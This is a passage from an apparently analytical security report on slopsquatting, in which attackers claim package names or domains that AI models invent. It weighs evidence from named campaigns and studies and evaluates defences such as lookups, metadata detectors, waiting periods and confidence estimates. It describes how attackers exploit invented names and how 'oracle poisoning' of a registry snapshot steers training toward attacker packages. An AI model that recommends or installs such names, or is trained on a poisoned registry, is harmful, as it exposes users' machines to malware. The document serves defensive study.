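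The name has a simpler explanation. ESLint, a program that checks JavaScript code, lets users leave out the prefix `eslint-plugin-` in their settings files, so the short form appears in many real projects. A person or a model can copy it into an install command. Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, found 88 more packages from the same source. They too call the campaign slopsquatting, but they say one group of names was chosen in the hope that developers would leave out a prefix.

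Other names in the campaign seem even less likely to have come from models. Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* (2025) added 83 packages to Koi's count and noted that the campaign imitated companies such as Adobe and Airbnb, which attackers could think of without a language model.

PhantomRaven may not have been a criminal attack. In March 2026 the packages' author told Misal and Raj's company, Endor Labs, that the aim was not malicious but to show companies that they were vulnerable, possibly in return for a bug bounty, a reward for reporting security flaws. Endor Labs softened its article in response and noted that no passwords or keys appeared to have left the affected machines, although Koi had reported the theft of both. It still objected that the packages collected far more data than such a demonstration needs, and that the author had used more than 50 accounts to hide their identity.

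npm has since put unused-imports under a security hold. In early February 2026 the name still drew 233 downloads a week. Durnas suggests that these came from AI advice, from older projects that depend on the package or from outdated documentation, and concedes that Aikido "can't prove what the attackers intend".

Two reports on the malicious packages that flooded npm in August 2026 do not show that models invented the packages' names. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* reported that one attacker had uploaded all of them within 48 hours. Despite its title, the article says only that the names "appear to" be either slopsquatted or randomly generated, and it includes no model output. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* describes names put together from a few recurring terms, such as "bnpl" (for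 "buy now, pay later"), and does not trace them to models either.

CloudSEK, another security company, traced the names to private packages used inside the Russian financial group Tinkoff, which now trades as T-Bank. By then the count of packages copying those names had reached 993. The malicious code also listed nine network addresses, three of which belonged to Tinkoff's own systems.

The attack was therefore *dependency confusion*, which exploits the names of private packages and which Birsan described in 2021. OpenSourceMalware had itself suggested a link to an earlier campaign called Moika. SafeDep classes that campaign as dependency confusion, and Microsoft (2026) likewise describes packages published under scopes that imitate those of real companies. The flood of packages is not evidence that attackers register names that models invent, and a count of slopsquatting attacks based on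 the headline would wrongly include hundreds of packages.

Attackers can also find unclaimed names without asking a model. SafeDep reports that on 12 August 2026 somebody uploaded 21 npm packages named after commands in Google's own packages, which are listed in public package descriptions. The attacker in the Clerk case also used the name of a command. As long as such lists are free and accurate, querying a model thousands of times may be a harder way to find a good name.

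### Invented domains

Netcraft's test of log-in questions shows how often a model could send a customer to the wrong site. The test is often cited as evidence that criminals exploit invented web addresses, but Netcraft did not report that anyone had registered any of the available domains. The widely repeated figure of 34% is the share of the 97 domains that did not belong to the brands, although Netcraft's opening paragraph applies it to the 131 hostnames (full site names, such as a log-in page's address within a company's domain).

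In both real incidents Netcraft describes, the attacker created the fake first, rather than claiming a name a model had invented. In one, a user asked the AI search engine Perplexity about logging in to the bank Wells Fargo, and it returned an existing fake page hosted on Google Sites. In the other, a criminal set up a fake service for the cryptocurrency Solana and promoted it with tutorials, forum answers and dozens of code repositories, apparently so that coding assistants would learn to recommend it. Netcraft found at least five people who had copied the code into their own projects, some of which showed signs of AI assistance.

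These criminals chose a name themselves and tried to get models to repeat it, rather than waiting for a model to invent one. This gives them much more control over the name and over the questions that lead to it.

Kaleli and Starov come closest to showing the attack itself. For Unit 42, their team gave two small models from 2025 a set of 685,339 program-written prompts about 913 brands, at three levels of randomness. The models returned 2.1 million different web addresses, of which 37% led nowhere. The team extracted about 250,000 unregistered domains from these and monitored whether anyone registered them.

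The total of 250,000 domains does not fit the team's own breakdown. About 87,630 of the dead addresses had an unregistered domain, which is too few to contain 250,000 different domains. The rest had an invented page or subdomain on what the team describes as an existing domain. Perhaps many of the invented subdomains also belonged to unregistered domains, but the team does not say so. The prompts were also designed to provoke inventions, for instance by asking for a brand's administrative dashboard, so the 37% does not describe what ordinary customers see.

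The models also returned 13,229 addresses, or 0.6%, that security systems already listed as malicious. The models may have repeated some of these from their training text, and the report doesn't separate those from invented addresses that an attacker happened to hold.

The evidence about attackers consists of six cases. In five of them, someone registered a domain for an attack 23, 35, 40, 45 or 51 days after the models had produced it. The report's summary gives a range of 18 to 51 days, but none of the six cases has a gap of 18. One of the five was a re-registration, so someone had thought of the name before.

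The most detailed case began on 8 March 2026, when the models produced 13 addresses on a domain resembling that of a postal service's online marketplace. On 31 March an attacker registered the domain and put up a copy of the marketplace that collected customers' card details. Files left on the server showed that the attacker had built the site with an AI coding assistant. Kaleli and Starov conclude that the attacker found the domain as their own team had, through a model's prediction. But the session logs they describe concern copying the marketplace and writing the server's software, and they report nothing from the logs that shows a model suggesting the domain.

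In the sixth case, by contrast, an attacker registered a domain made of a bank's name and the word "business" on 1 April 2025, about 11 months before the team's models produced it. Kaleli and Starov take this as proof that the name was "structurally inevitable". If it was, an attacker could also think of it without a model. The case also contradicts their statement that both models came out before the malicious domains were registered, because one model was released in June 2025.

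Criminals were combining brand names with words such as "login" long before chatbots existed. The watch list held about 270 domains for each brand, so some were bound to match the next fake site. The report does not give the number of the 250,000 domains that anyone registered in the same period, or the number of fake sites for the same brands that were not on the list. Without both numbers, readers cannot judge whether the models predicted anything. The report also lacks a comparison list of domains made by joining brands to common words. Unit 42's parent company sells protection against this kind of attack, and Netcraft sells the removal of fake sites, so both have a commercial reason to find the threat serious.

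### An accidental experiment

Churilov, who had no product to sell, obtained the only systematic data on what happens to invented names by accident. On 29 April 2026 he sent PyPI and Socket his list of shared names in confidence, and the next day he mistakenly published it in his public code repository and in an open archive. He noticed the mistake in July but did not remove the list completely until 7 November, and a stranger's copy is still online.

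If attackers look for lists like this one, they should have registered the names Churilov published more often than similar names he didn't publish. He wrote down his groups of names and his main test before he checked the registries, though we have only his word for the plan's date because he stored it on his own computer. The main test compares published names with unpublished names that exactly four of the five models invented, and it includes only names with a counterpart of similar length and frequency in the other group.

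| Names | Number | Registered by 7 November |
|---|---|---|
| All published names | 104 | 1 (1.0%) |
| All unpublished names | 2,178 | 24 (1.1%) |
| Published names in the main test | 87 | 0 |
| Unpublished names in the main test | 101 | 2 (2.0%) |

Publication had no visible effect. The difference in the main test was −2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.9 to +2.5, $p = 0.50$), which chance could easily produce.

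However, the experiment was too small to detect anything but a large effect. With groups of this size and a normal registration rate of 1%, it could reliably detect only a rise to about 10.5%, so publication could have tripled the rate undetected. The upper limit of 2.5 points is low partly by chance, since it would have been 4.2 points if nobody had registered the two unpublished names.

The registries' rules had also kept outsiders from claiming about 60% of the names on the original list. If the same share applies to the 87 names in the main test, only about 35 were open, and the upper limit rises to roughly 8 points. The list may also have had few readers. The archive recorded 20 downloads, and Churilov knows of one public copy.

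The experiment directly tests only whether attackers read published lists, but attackers can also question the models themselves. Anyone who questions several models will soon come across the names that all of them invent, so attackers who work this way should prefer those names whether or not a list exists. The registration rates of 1.0% and 1.1% show no such preference, although the closed names weaken this comparison too.

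Over about six months, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names. Of the unpublished names that were registered, half were taken within 89 days. One of the 25 was an npm package containing malware, which npm removed. Another was an empty package whose publisher said it was there to reserve the name, and the one published name among the 25 also held an empty package. Churilov did not open the other 22, which may be attacks, precautions by defenders or honest projects whose developers liked the same name.

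These counts give a rough range for $a$, the chance that an attacker holds an invented name when a user acts on it. After six months, $a$ is between 0.04%, if only the confirmed case was an attack, and 1.0%, if all 22 unopened packages were malicious too. If a model gives 100,000 package names and 4% of them are invented, between 2 and 40 of its answers would lead to an attacker's package. The estimate assumes that attackers choose names without regard to how often models give them. If they choose the names that models give most often, the true number is higher.

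It also leaves out every name that an attacker had taken before the models answered in April 2026, because Churilov does not count those names as invented. At least 23 of the package names the models suggested had once hosted malware. These are the 13 npm names under a security hold and ten PyPI names whose malware records date from before 2026.

The overlap does not show that attackers took those names from a model. Attackers may have made up plausible names that models later made up too. The models may also have learned the names from training text written while the packages were online, or from reports about the malware. The order matters less to users, since in each case the model is recommending a name that an attacker has already chosen to use.

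### What would settle the question

Attackers may take names from models, or attackers and models may independently arrive at the same plausible names. Nearly all the evidence fits both explanations equally well. If the second is correct, a model that stopped inventing names would leave attackers with fewer victims, but they would still think of just as many names to claim.

A larger experiment with a proper comparison group could distinguish between the two explanations. For each invented name, a researcher would choose an unregistered name of similar length and form that no model gives, and track whether either gets registered. To detect a rise in registrations from 1% to 2%, the study would need about 2,300 names in each group, and Churilov's data already contain nearly enough for one group. Someone would also have to inspect the packages that appear under these names, which Churilov chose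 not to do.

Another approach is to look at names people are unlikely to think of. According to Durnas, about half of the invented names in Spracklen and colleagues' study were pure fabrications, not based on any real package. The malicious names in the published cases are mostly easy to guess, such as a plugin without its prefix or a bank's name followed by "business". If malware also appeared under the strange names, coincidence would be a poor explanation.

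The release of a new model is a chance to test whether attackers question models to find invented names. Some names will come only from that model, so if they do, registrations of those names should rise soon after the release. PyPI could run a safer version of this test just by counting attempts to register names it already prohibits. Every such attempt fails, so no user would be at risk.

The most direct evidence would be the attackers' own records. A single session log in which an attacker asks a model for names and then registers one would prove that this happens, though not how often. Such records sometimes survive. In the case of the fake postal marketplace, investigators recovered logs of the attacker's work with a coding assistant.

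## Whether checking that a name exists makes it safe

The usual advice to anyone who gets a package name from a model is to check that the package exists before installing it. The check takes one request to the registry and catches nearly all invented names. Suppose a model gives 100,000 package names, 4% of them invented, and that within six months people register 1.1% of the invented ones. Both figures are close to Churilov's results. A lookup after those six months sorts the names like this:

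| | Names given | Lookup rejects | Lookup accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real packages | 96,000 | 0 | 96,000 |
| Invented names | 4,000 | 3,956 | 44 |

A name that passes is therefore invented with a probability of 44 in 96,044, or about 0.05%, compared with 4% before the lookup. If $m$ is the share of names that are invented and $s$ is the share of those that somebody has registered, Bayes' rule gives

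$$P(\text{invented} \mid \text{resolves}) = \frac{m\,s}{(1-m) + m\,s}$$

With 10% of the invented names registered instead of 1.1%, the result is about 0.4%.

The 3,956 rejected names could not have harmed anyone that day, because the install command queries the same registry and stops with an error if nobody holds the name. All 44 names that a stranger could use for an attack pass the check. A lookup just before installation therefore prevents no attacks, though it saves some confusion.

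A lookup is more useful when the model answers, because it keeps unregistered names out of scripts and instructions that people will run later. The name react-codeshift would not have spread if the person who uploaded the skills containing it had looked it up first.

The calculation also mixes two kinds of rate. The 4% is a share of mentions, so a name given ten times counts ten times, while the 1.1% is a share of different names, each counted once. The 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented make up 42% of the mentions of invented names. If attackers held all of them, about 1.7% of the names that pass a lookup would be invented, although registry rules keep outsiders from claiming many of the 104.

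However, Churilov confirmed malware behind only one of the 25 names that people registered. Counting that case alone, a name that passes the existence check leads to newly registered malware about once in 55,000 times.

The biggest problem is that the row of real packages includes every name that existed when the model answered, even names that didn't lead to what the user wanted or that an attacker already held.

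### Names that resolve to the wrong package

In *Slopsquatting* (2026), the developer Tim Schipper looked up four package names that researchers had listed as invented by AI models. On 2 September 2026, all four existed on PyPI.

| Name | What it leads to | What the user probably wanted |
|---|---|---|
| `pil` | A long-dormant package with six releases | `pillow`, for images |
| `faiss` | A package with a single release, from April 2019 | `faiss-cpu`, for similarity search |
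| `tabula` | A formatter for text tables, last updated in 2012 | `tabula-py`, for extracting tables from PDFs |
| `haystack` | A tool for searching a program's memory, last updated in 2017 | `haystack-ai`, for building applications on language models |

Nothing suggests that any of these packages is an attack. At least three of them had their last release years before ChatGPT appeared, so their owners cannot have been trying to exploit chatbots. An existence check does not show what a package is for.

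*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) describes a detector for package names invented by small models that people run on their own computers. In 385 runs, the detector flagged 179 names as invented, but 90 of them already existed on PyPI. Raj and Sahu conclude that about half of the names these models invent are already on PyPI as "squats or low-quality lookalikes", and that checking whether a name exists would miss them.

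That conclusion is probably too strong. The detector also collects names from import statements, and these can differ from package names. For example, users install `faiss-cpu` but import `faiss`. Six of the flagged names, including all four in the table, are the correct import names of the packages users wanted, and they account for 54 of the 90 flags. The detector has a list of such pairs but uses it only when PyPI has no package under the import name. Many of the flags may therefore be on correct code. Raj and Sahu also say they have not checked every flagged package.

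The mismatch can still cause trouble, because if the package is missing, Python reports that there is no module named `faiss`, and the obvious next step for a programmer or an agent is to run `pip install faiss`.

A lookup can also flag legitimate names. Four of the npm names that Churilov first reported as invented, such as `@ember/service`, are valid imports that come with a larger package, `ember-source`, and have no npm entry of their own. Schipper searched a month of records from his own coding agents and found 34 different package names in their install commands. Only one was missing from the registries, a tool he had written himself and never published. An early version of his search script also picked up ordinary English words by mistake, and these passed the lookup because packages with those names exist. One was `both`, a package whose whole description is an error message about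 a missing file.

Rejecting a name doesn't supply the right one. In Raj and Sahu's main test of 300 prompts, the detector sent 114 back to the model to retry, and only 28 of those then produced acceptable code. A larger model from the same family fixed 14 of the 85 cases passed on to it, and often repeated the same invented names. About a third of the prompts were designed to provoke invented names, so ordinary users would see fewer failures.

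### Judging a package by its public record

Hillah and colleagues define the danger better, and their detector estimates the probability that an imported name is "non-existent or attacker-registered". They point out that a lookup can find only non-existent names, because PyPI returns the same response for an attacker's package as for any other. They therefore add rules based on a package's *metadata*, the public record of its age, releases, author and summary.

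Each rule has a *Beta prior*, a probability distribution that describes how often its designers expect the rule to be right. The average of a Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$) prior is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The sum $\alpha+\beta$ works like a number of past cases, so a prior with a larger sum takes more evidence to shift.

| What the detector finds | Prior | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The name is not on PyPI | Beta(98, 2) | 0.98 |
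| The name is not on PyPI but is one character away from one that is | Beta(99, 1) | 0.99 |
| The package is under 180 days old and has one release | Beta(4, 6) | 0.40 |
| The package is under 180 days old and names no author | Beta(3, 7) | 0.30 |
| The package is under 180 days old and has a summary of at most one word | Beta(2.5, 7.5) | 0.25 |

If several metadata rules apply, the detector uses the highest probability. When someone investigates a flagged package, a confirmed case adds 1 to the rule's $\alpha$ and a false alarm adds 1 to its $\beta$.

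Hillah and colleagues' main example is `pyzenith`, a package that first appeared on PyPI in December 2025. It has 18 releases and a plausible description, but its author field is empty, so the detector gives it a probability of 0.30. One false alarm would lower the rule's probability to 3/11, or about 0.27, and 20 would lower it to 3/30, or 0.10. (The paper prints 0.13 for the last figure, but its formula gives 0.10.) Hillah and colleagues do not accuse the package of anything. They suggest that a person review names with scores like this, and that software block only names with much higher scores.

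The 0.30 is a guess, which the paper labels as engineering judgement. The paper also calls it a posterior, which usually means a probability updated with evidence, but nobody had yet investigated any flagged packages, so there was no evidence to update it with.

In a test on 1,734 code samples, the metadata rules added ten flags to those from the registry rules and removed none. A McNemar test, which checks whether two detectors disagree in one direction more often than chance would explain, gives $p = 2 \times (1/2)^{10} \approx 0.002$. According to the paper, this figure means little. The fuller detector contains every rule of the simpler one, so it could not have removed a flag. The ten flags also come from only two packages, six from `pyzenith` and four from `chartcraft`. Counting packages instead of flags gives $p = 0.5$.

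The models did not invent these two names either. The researchers named the libraries in their prompts for code, and both packages were already on PyPI. The test shows that the metadata rules can flag a young package that passes a lookup, but not that they can find an attacker's package.

The reported calibration has a similar limit. Hillah and colleagues used a PyPI lookup to decide which flags were right, so every name that resolves counts as "not hallucinated". The ECE on flagged samples was 0.016 with the registry rules alone and 0.029 with the metadata rules added. It rose because all ten extra flags counted as false alarms, as they would have even if both packages had contained malware. A detector that correctly identified such malware and gave those flags 90% confidence would have had an even higher ECE, about 0.05.

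The low ECE therefore means that the detector's confidence is well calibrated against registry lookups. It provides no evidence about how well the detector handles names that attackers have registered, which are the half of the definition that justified building it.

Attackers can also adapt to rules like these by filling in an author's name, uploading a second release or waiting 180 days. Raj and Sahu's detector gets 82% of its signal from two metadata fields, the number of maintainers and a link to GitHub. A one-line rule using only those two did just as well in their tests. Raj and Sahu did not test faked metadata, and they acknowledge that legitimate new packages look suspicious for months.

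### Oracle poisoning

When a lookup accepts an attacker's package, the user is no worse off than without the lookup. The same mistake does more damage if a developer trains a model on the results. Adaptive Unlearning checks the package names a model produces against a saved copy of PyPI's index, then trains the model to make listed names more likely and unlisted names less likely. If an attacker registers an invented name before the developer saves the index, training makes that name more likely instead of less likely.

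Spracklen and colleagues call this *oracle poisoning*. The oracle is the source that labels names as valid or invented. They describe the failure as silent because nothing in training distinguishes an attacker's registration from an honest one. The final test uses the same kind of lookup, so the model would be measured as inventing fewer names even as it learned to recommend the attacker's package.

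The label for a name can change depending on when the index was saved. Lanyado registered the name huggingface-cli in December 2023. Training with an index saved that November would have made a model less likely to suggest the name, while training with one saved after the registration would have made the model more likely to suggest it.

Churilov concludes that the conditions for oracle poisoning occur, but rarely, since people registered only about 1% of the invented names in six months. But an attacker who knew that a developer trained models this way could target the names a model gives most often, which are both the easiest to find and the ones that training would reinforce most.

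### Lists of approved names

Spracklen and colleagues propose training only on a copy of the registry that somebody has audited for such registrations. Linux distributions already work in a similar way. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), software reaches users of Fedora or Homebrew only after a review, and a new upload to Debian normally spends 2 to 10 days in an unstable version before it moves on. A new release on PyPI or npm, by contrast, is available worldwide within seconds. The distributions' approach takes reviewers' time and slows updates, and auditing all 857,000 names on PyPI would take far more work. A developer who only needs labels for training could audit just the names the model gives that are missing from an older copy of the index.

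Any saved list also goes out of date. Churilov's first results relied on lists from 2025. When he checked 2,464 names counted as invented against the live registries, 161 were packages that already existed when the models answered. A developer who trained a model on the old lists would have taught it to avoid these real packages.

*PackMonitor* applies a list while the model is writing. It works in four steps:

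1. A program follows the model's output and waits for a `pip install` command inside a block of code.
2. Once the command appears, the program compares the letters of the package name so far with a list of 706,618 PyPI names.
3. It sets the probability of every token that cannot continue a listed name to zero.
4. It lets the model end the name only where a listed name ends.

In tests on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of unlisted names fell from 3–8% to zero. Answers took 7% to 28% longer, and scores on a standard coding test did not change. Preparing the list takes about four seconds, but the program can save the result and reload it in less than a tenth of a second.

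The guarantee covers only whether a name is on the list. The study did not measure whether the packages suited the task, and they may not have, because a model that is about to write an unlisted name has to finish it as a listed one. The user may then install an unrelated package, or one that an attacker registered before somebody saved the list, instead of seeing an error message. One model, CodeLlama, recommended 1,514 packages with the restriction and 1,004 without it, so it was not simply replacing unlisted names one for one.

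The study recommends updating the list regularly, but each update also adds any names attackers have registered since the last one. Without updates, the model cannot recommend new software, and by July 2026 PyPI had about 150,000 more names than the list in the study. The method also works only for those who run the model themselves, because it requires changing the model's token probabilities. The tested version does not cover the files in which projects list their packages, or the commands that agents run.

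### Waiting periods

A waiting period, or *cooldown*, makes the install software ignore any release younger than a set age. If an attacker registered a name two days ago and the waiting period is a week, the installation fails as if nobody had registered the name.

The feature has spread quickly. pnpm, an alternative to npm's installer, has waited one day by default since version 11.0, according to mcollina's *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*. Dependabot, GitHub's automatic package updater, now waits three days unless a project changes the setting. Before that default existed, *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had turned the feature on within ten months. Most settings with a general delay used seven days. The study did not measure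 how many attacks this stopped.

The evidence that waiting works comes mainly from past attacks. The developer William Woodruff examined ten, and in eight the malicious release was available for less than a week. In March 2026 an attacker published malicious releases of Axios, a widely used JavaScript package, and people discovered them in about three hours. Datadog Security Labs estimates that waiting 12 hours would have stopped both that attack and an earlier one.

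Those figures may not apply to slopsquatting. Thousands of projects use Axios, so a malicious release soon attracts attention, whereas a new package registered under an invented name may get only a few downloads a day. Automated scanners also examine new packages, but Datadog warns that patient attackers may delay the harmful behaviour until the waiting period ends. An attacker holding an invented name has little reason to hurry, since models may keep suggesting it for months. A waiting period also doesn't block packages that attackers registered long before the model answered.

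The main drawback of waiting is that fixes also arrive late. Most tools therefore let users exempt certain packages, and Dependabot skips the delay for security updates. Another drawback is that npm's install program has to download a package's full record to find the release dates, and a popular package's record can be several megabytes.

For GitHub Actions, the scripts that automate work on GitHub, Dependabot measures a release's age from the date of the underlying code change rather than the release date. Code written 100 days ago and released yesterday therefore passes a seven-day wait immediately.

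### Pinned hashes and checks on domains

A waiting period cannot help if the attacker publishes no new release. *Dependency cooldowns* describes attacks on code repositories in which someone redirects an existing tag (the label that marks a version) to different code. The tag still looks old and familiar. The article recommends *pinning*, which here means referring to the code by its hash instead of its tag, so a redirected tag has no effect.

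Like lock files, pinning protects only against later changes, so it helps little with a name a model has just suggested. Somebody also has to approve a new hash for every update.

For web addresses, the closest thing to an existence check is seeing whether the site loads, but a fake log-in page loads too. The domain's registration date is more informative. A domain that lapses and is registered again gets a new date, which can reveal a change of owner even though the address stays the same. In the five cases where Unit 42 saw an attacker register a phantom domain, a browser or agent that refused domains less than 30 days old would have protected customers during each fake site's first month.

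Such a rule would also block legitimate new sites for a month. It would miss a domain that had been sold, because a sale doesn't change the registration date.

Registries can check domains for their users, as PyPI does with the domains in its accounts' email addresses. Tanaka and colleagues cite earlier research on npm that treated a maintainer's expired domain as a sign that a package was at risk. These checks can also affect honest owners who let a domain lapse, since they may have to recover their accounts some other way.

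None of these measures would stop a user who wanted `tabula-py` from installing `tabula`, which is on every complete list, is more than ten years old and has presumably kept the same contents. To catch the mistake, the user would have to read the package's description, which takes a few seconds and shows that it formats text tables. An agent could do the same before each installation. But an attacker who claims an invented name also writes the package's description, and can make it match the purpose given in the model's answer.

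## Whether calibrated confidence protects the user

A registry lookup shows only whether a name is registered. A confidence figure could help users judge how far to trust a name, even a registered one, but it can mislead them if it gives the probability of the wrong event.

### A thousand packages at 95% confidence

Suppose a coding assistant suggests 1,000 packages, each with 95% confidence. Of these, 950 exist and are the packages the user needs, and the other 50 names are unregistered, so the assistant is perfectly calibrated. An attacker then registers 10 of the 50. Users try to install each package once. A failed installation counts as 1 unit of harm and a compromised computer as 10,000.

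| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, scored on existence | 95% | 96% |
| ECE, scored on existence | 0 | 0.01 |
| Brier score, scored on existence | 0.0475 | 0.0385 |
| Accuracy, scored on "exists and is the thing meant" | 95% | 95% |
| ECE, scored on "exists and is the thing meant" | 0 | 0 |
| Total loss | 50 | 100,040 |

The loss is now two thousand times larger, because 10 of the 50 failed installations have become compromised computers. As in the earlier ten-name example, accuracy and the Brier score improve on the existence test, while the ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rises only because the assistant now looks underconfident. A developer who recalibrated the assistant against the registry would raise its confidence to 96%. The stricter test gives the same result as before, because it counts an error message and an attacker's package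 as equal mistakes.

A single probability of failure does not distinguish between finding no package, a loss of 1 unit, and installing an attacker's package, a loss of 10,000. If the assistant instead forecast a 95% chance of the right package, a 4% chance of no package and a 1% chance of an attacker's package, the user could calculate an expected loss of about 100 units per installation, up from 0.05 when the only possible failure was finding no package.

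Real attackers seem to be much less active than this one. In Churilov's data, people registered about 1% of invented names in six months, not 20%, and most of those packages may be harmless. But even one malicious registration among the 50 names would raise the loss to 10,049.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

The confidence score that takes the least computation comes from the probability the model assigns to each token as it writes. If a package name has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the name's probability is about 0.68. Long names score lower simply because they have more tokens, so researchers often use the geometric average instead, which is 0.88 here. Both figures describe how likely the model was to write the name, not how likely the package is to exist. *CLSGen* (2026) adds that the result depends on how the model splits words into tokens.

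The training that turns a base model into a chatbot can make its token probabilities less well calibrated. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), asking the chatbot to state its confidence as a number can then work better than reading those probabilities, though the numbers it gives are often still too high.

How much better depends on the model and the task. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. In 80.7% of the readable replies, the model stated the highest possible confidence, whether its answer was right or wrong. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) put very hard expert questions to ten models, the newest from December 2025, and found ECEs between 0.47 and 0.85. The ECEs would be lower on easier questions.

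Package names may be a more favourable case. Spracklen and colleagues asked four models from 2023–24 whether particular names were valid Python packages. Three were right more than 75% of the time about names they had generated. The fourth, CodeLlama, called most names valid.

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Semantic entropy* groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups:

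$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. A second language model usually judges this, but with package names a program can compare the strings. Ten identical names give an entropy of 0, an even split between two names gives 0.69, and ten different names give 2.30.

Researchers usually judge such methods by their *AUROC*, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5. In the multimodal study, a relative of semantic entropy had the best AUROC on 11 of 12 models. But a method can rank answers fairly well even when its confidence scores are far from the actual rates of correct answers. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) tested semantic entropy on a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters.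 On one benchmark, it had an AUROC of 0.77 but an ECE of 0.45. On another, its AUROC was only 0.54.

The best recent results come from *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal states as it writes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for the names, dates and citations in long answers and label each one as supported or not. They trained a probe to predict the labels. On Llama-3.3-70B it reached an AUROC of 0.87, or 0.90 when they made small adjustments to the model, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. A probe needs almost no extra computation and can flag a name before the model has finished its answer.

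The labels contain errors. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When Obeso and colleagues planted false details in Wikipedia passages, the labelling found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Their results cover people, places and references, so these figures may not apply to package names.

Unlike a lookup, all these signals stay the same when somebody registers a name, unless the model searches the web. A probe that recognised the 50 invented names in the example as guesses would still recognise them after the attack. This protection disappears if a developer turns the signals into probabilities by comparing them with the current registry, because the attacker's ten names then count as evidence that such guesses are often right.

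### Mistakes that a model repeats

An attacker wants names that a model gives repeatedly, and agreement between samples makes those same names look reliable. In Spracklen and colleagues' repeat test, 43% of invented names appeared in all ten runs. If the name is the whole answer, its semantic entropy across those runs is zero, the same as for a real package that the model names every time.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured this effect on trivia and science questions. They sampled 15 extra answers to each question and separated errors that the model repeated every time from errors that varied. The table gives the range of AUROCs over four models (7 to 14 billion parameters) and two question sets.

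| Method | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe combined with one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy collapses partly because the test selects errors that show no variation. Right answers sometimes vary a little, so they can look less certain than the errors on this measure, which explains the scores below 0.5. But the other methods also did worse, which the selection rule doesn't force. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones.

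A second model helps because it usually makes different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. A second model would help least with the package names that all five of Churilov's models invented.

Package names seem to behave like the quiz questions. The *USENIX Package Hallucination Poster*, which summarizes Spracklen and colleagues' study, reports that the invented package was often the model's most probable choice. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, making eight small models always choose the most likely token reduced the average rate of invention only from 29.7% to 25.6%, so most of the inventions did not depend on randomly picking an unlikely token.

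The same study tested a defence called Nudging, in which another model takes over whenever the first model's most likely token has a probability below 0.4. For JavaScript, this cut a small Qwen model's rate from 40.4% to 12.3% but raised a DeepSeek model's from 10.2% to 32.0%. Whether it helps to switch models when confidence is low evidently depends on the first model.

*WildCode Revisited* (2025) reports contrary evidence. It examined code from real chatbot conversations and found that no module name that recurred in hundreds of code samples was invented. Newer models given the same prompts tended to make one-off mistakes rather than all invent the same package.

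These results are compatible because repeating one question is different from counting how often a name appears across thousands of questions. A model may give the same answer ten times because of a single wrong association, but a name that appears in hundreds of unrelated conversations is probably a popular package. Even the names that all of Churilov's models invented appeared only rarely, so a developer with access to many users' conversations could treat a low overall count as a warning, though legitimate new packages would also have low counts.

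Nobody appears to have measured how confident models are in the invented package names they repeat, or in those that attackers have registered. Churilov took only one sample per question, so his data cannot show whether repeated answers agree. A fairly small experiment could test this by asking each question that produced an invented name 20 times, then comparing the confidence signals for names that recur with those for names that don't. For now, the claim that models appear confident in the names most useful to attackers rests mainly on evidence from quiz questions.

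### Calibration against an adversary

A branch of statistics asks whether a forecaster can stay calibrated when somebody is trying to prevent it. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026) describes the problem as a game of $T$ rounds. In each round the forecaster states a probability and, at the same moment, an adversary decides whether the event happens. Both then see the result. The total calibration error is

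$$\text{calerr}(T) = \sum_{p} \bigl| m_T(p) - p\,n_T(p) \bigr|$$

where $n_T(p)$ is the number of rounds in which the forecast was $p$, and $m_T(p)$ is the number of those rounds in which the event happened. Dividing by $T$ gives an ECE with a separate bin for every forecast.

*U-Calibration* (2023) explains that if a forecaster follows a fixed rule, an adversary who controls the event can work out each forecast in advance, prevent the event whenever the forecast is at least 50%, and make it happen otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

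In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can avoid this by choosing its forecasts partly at random. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) gives the formal guarantee that, against any adversary, however it adapts, the average calibration error goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) describes a method that needs only a little randomness, which it uses to round a fixed forecast slightly up or down. If the forecaster picks 49% or 51% by chance, an adversary who wants to contradict it does not know which side of 50% the forecast will fall on.

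Foster and Vohra's bound on the total error after $T$ forecasts grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, so the bound on the average error shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/3}$. Ignoring the constant factor, the average bound is 0.1 after 1,000 forecasts and 0.01 after a million.

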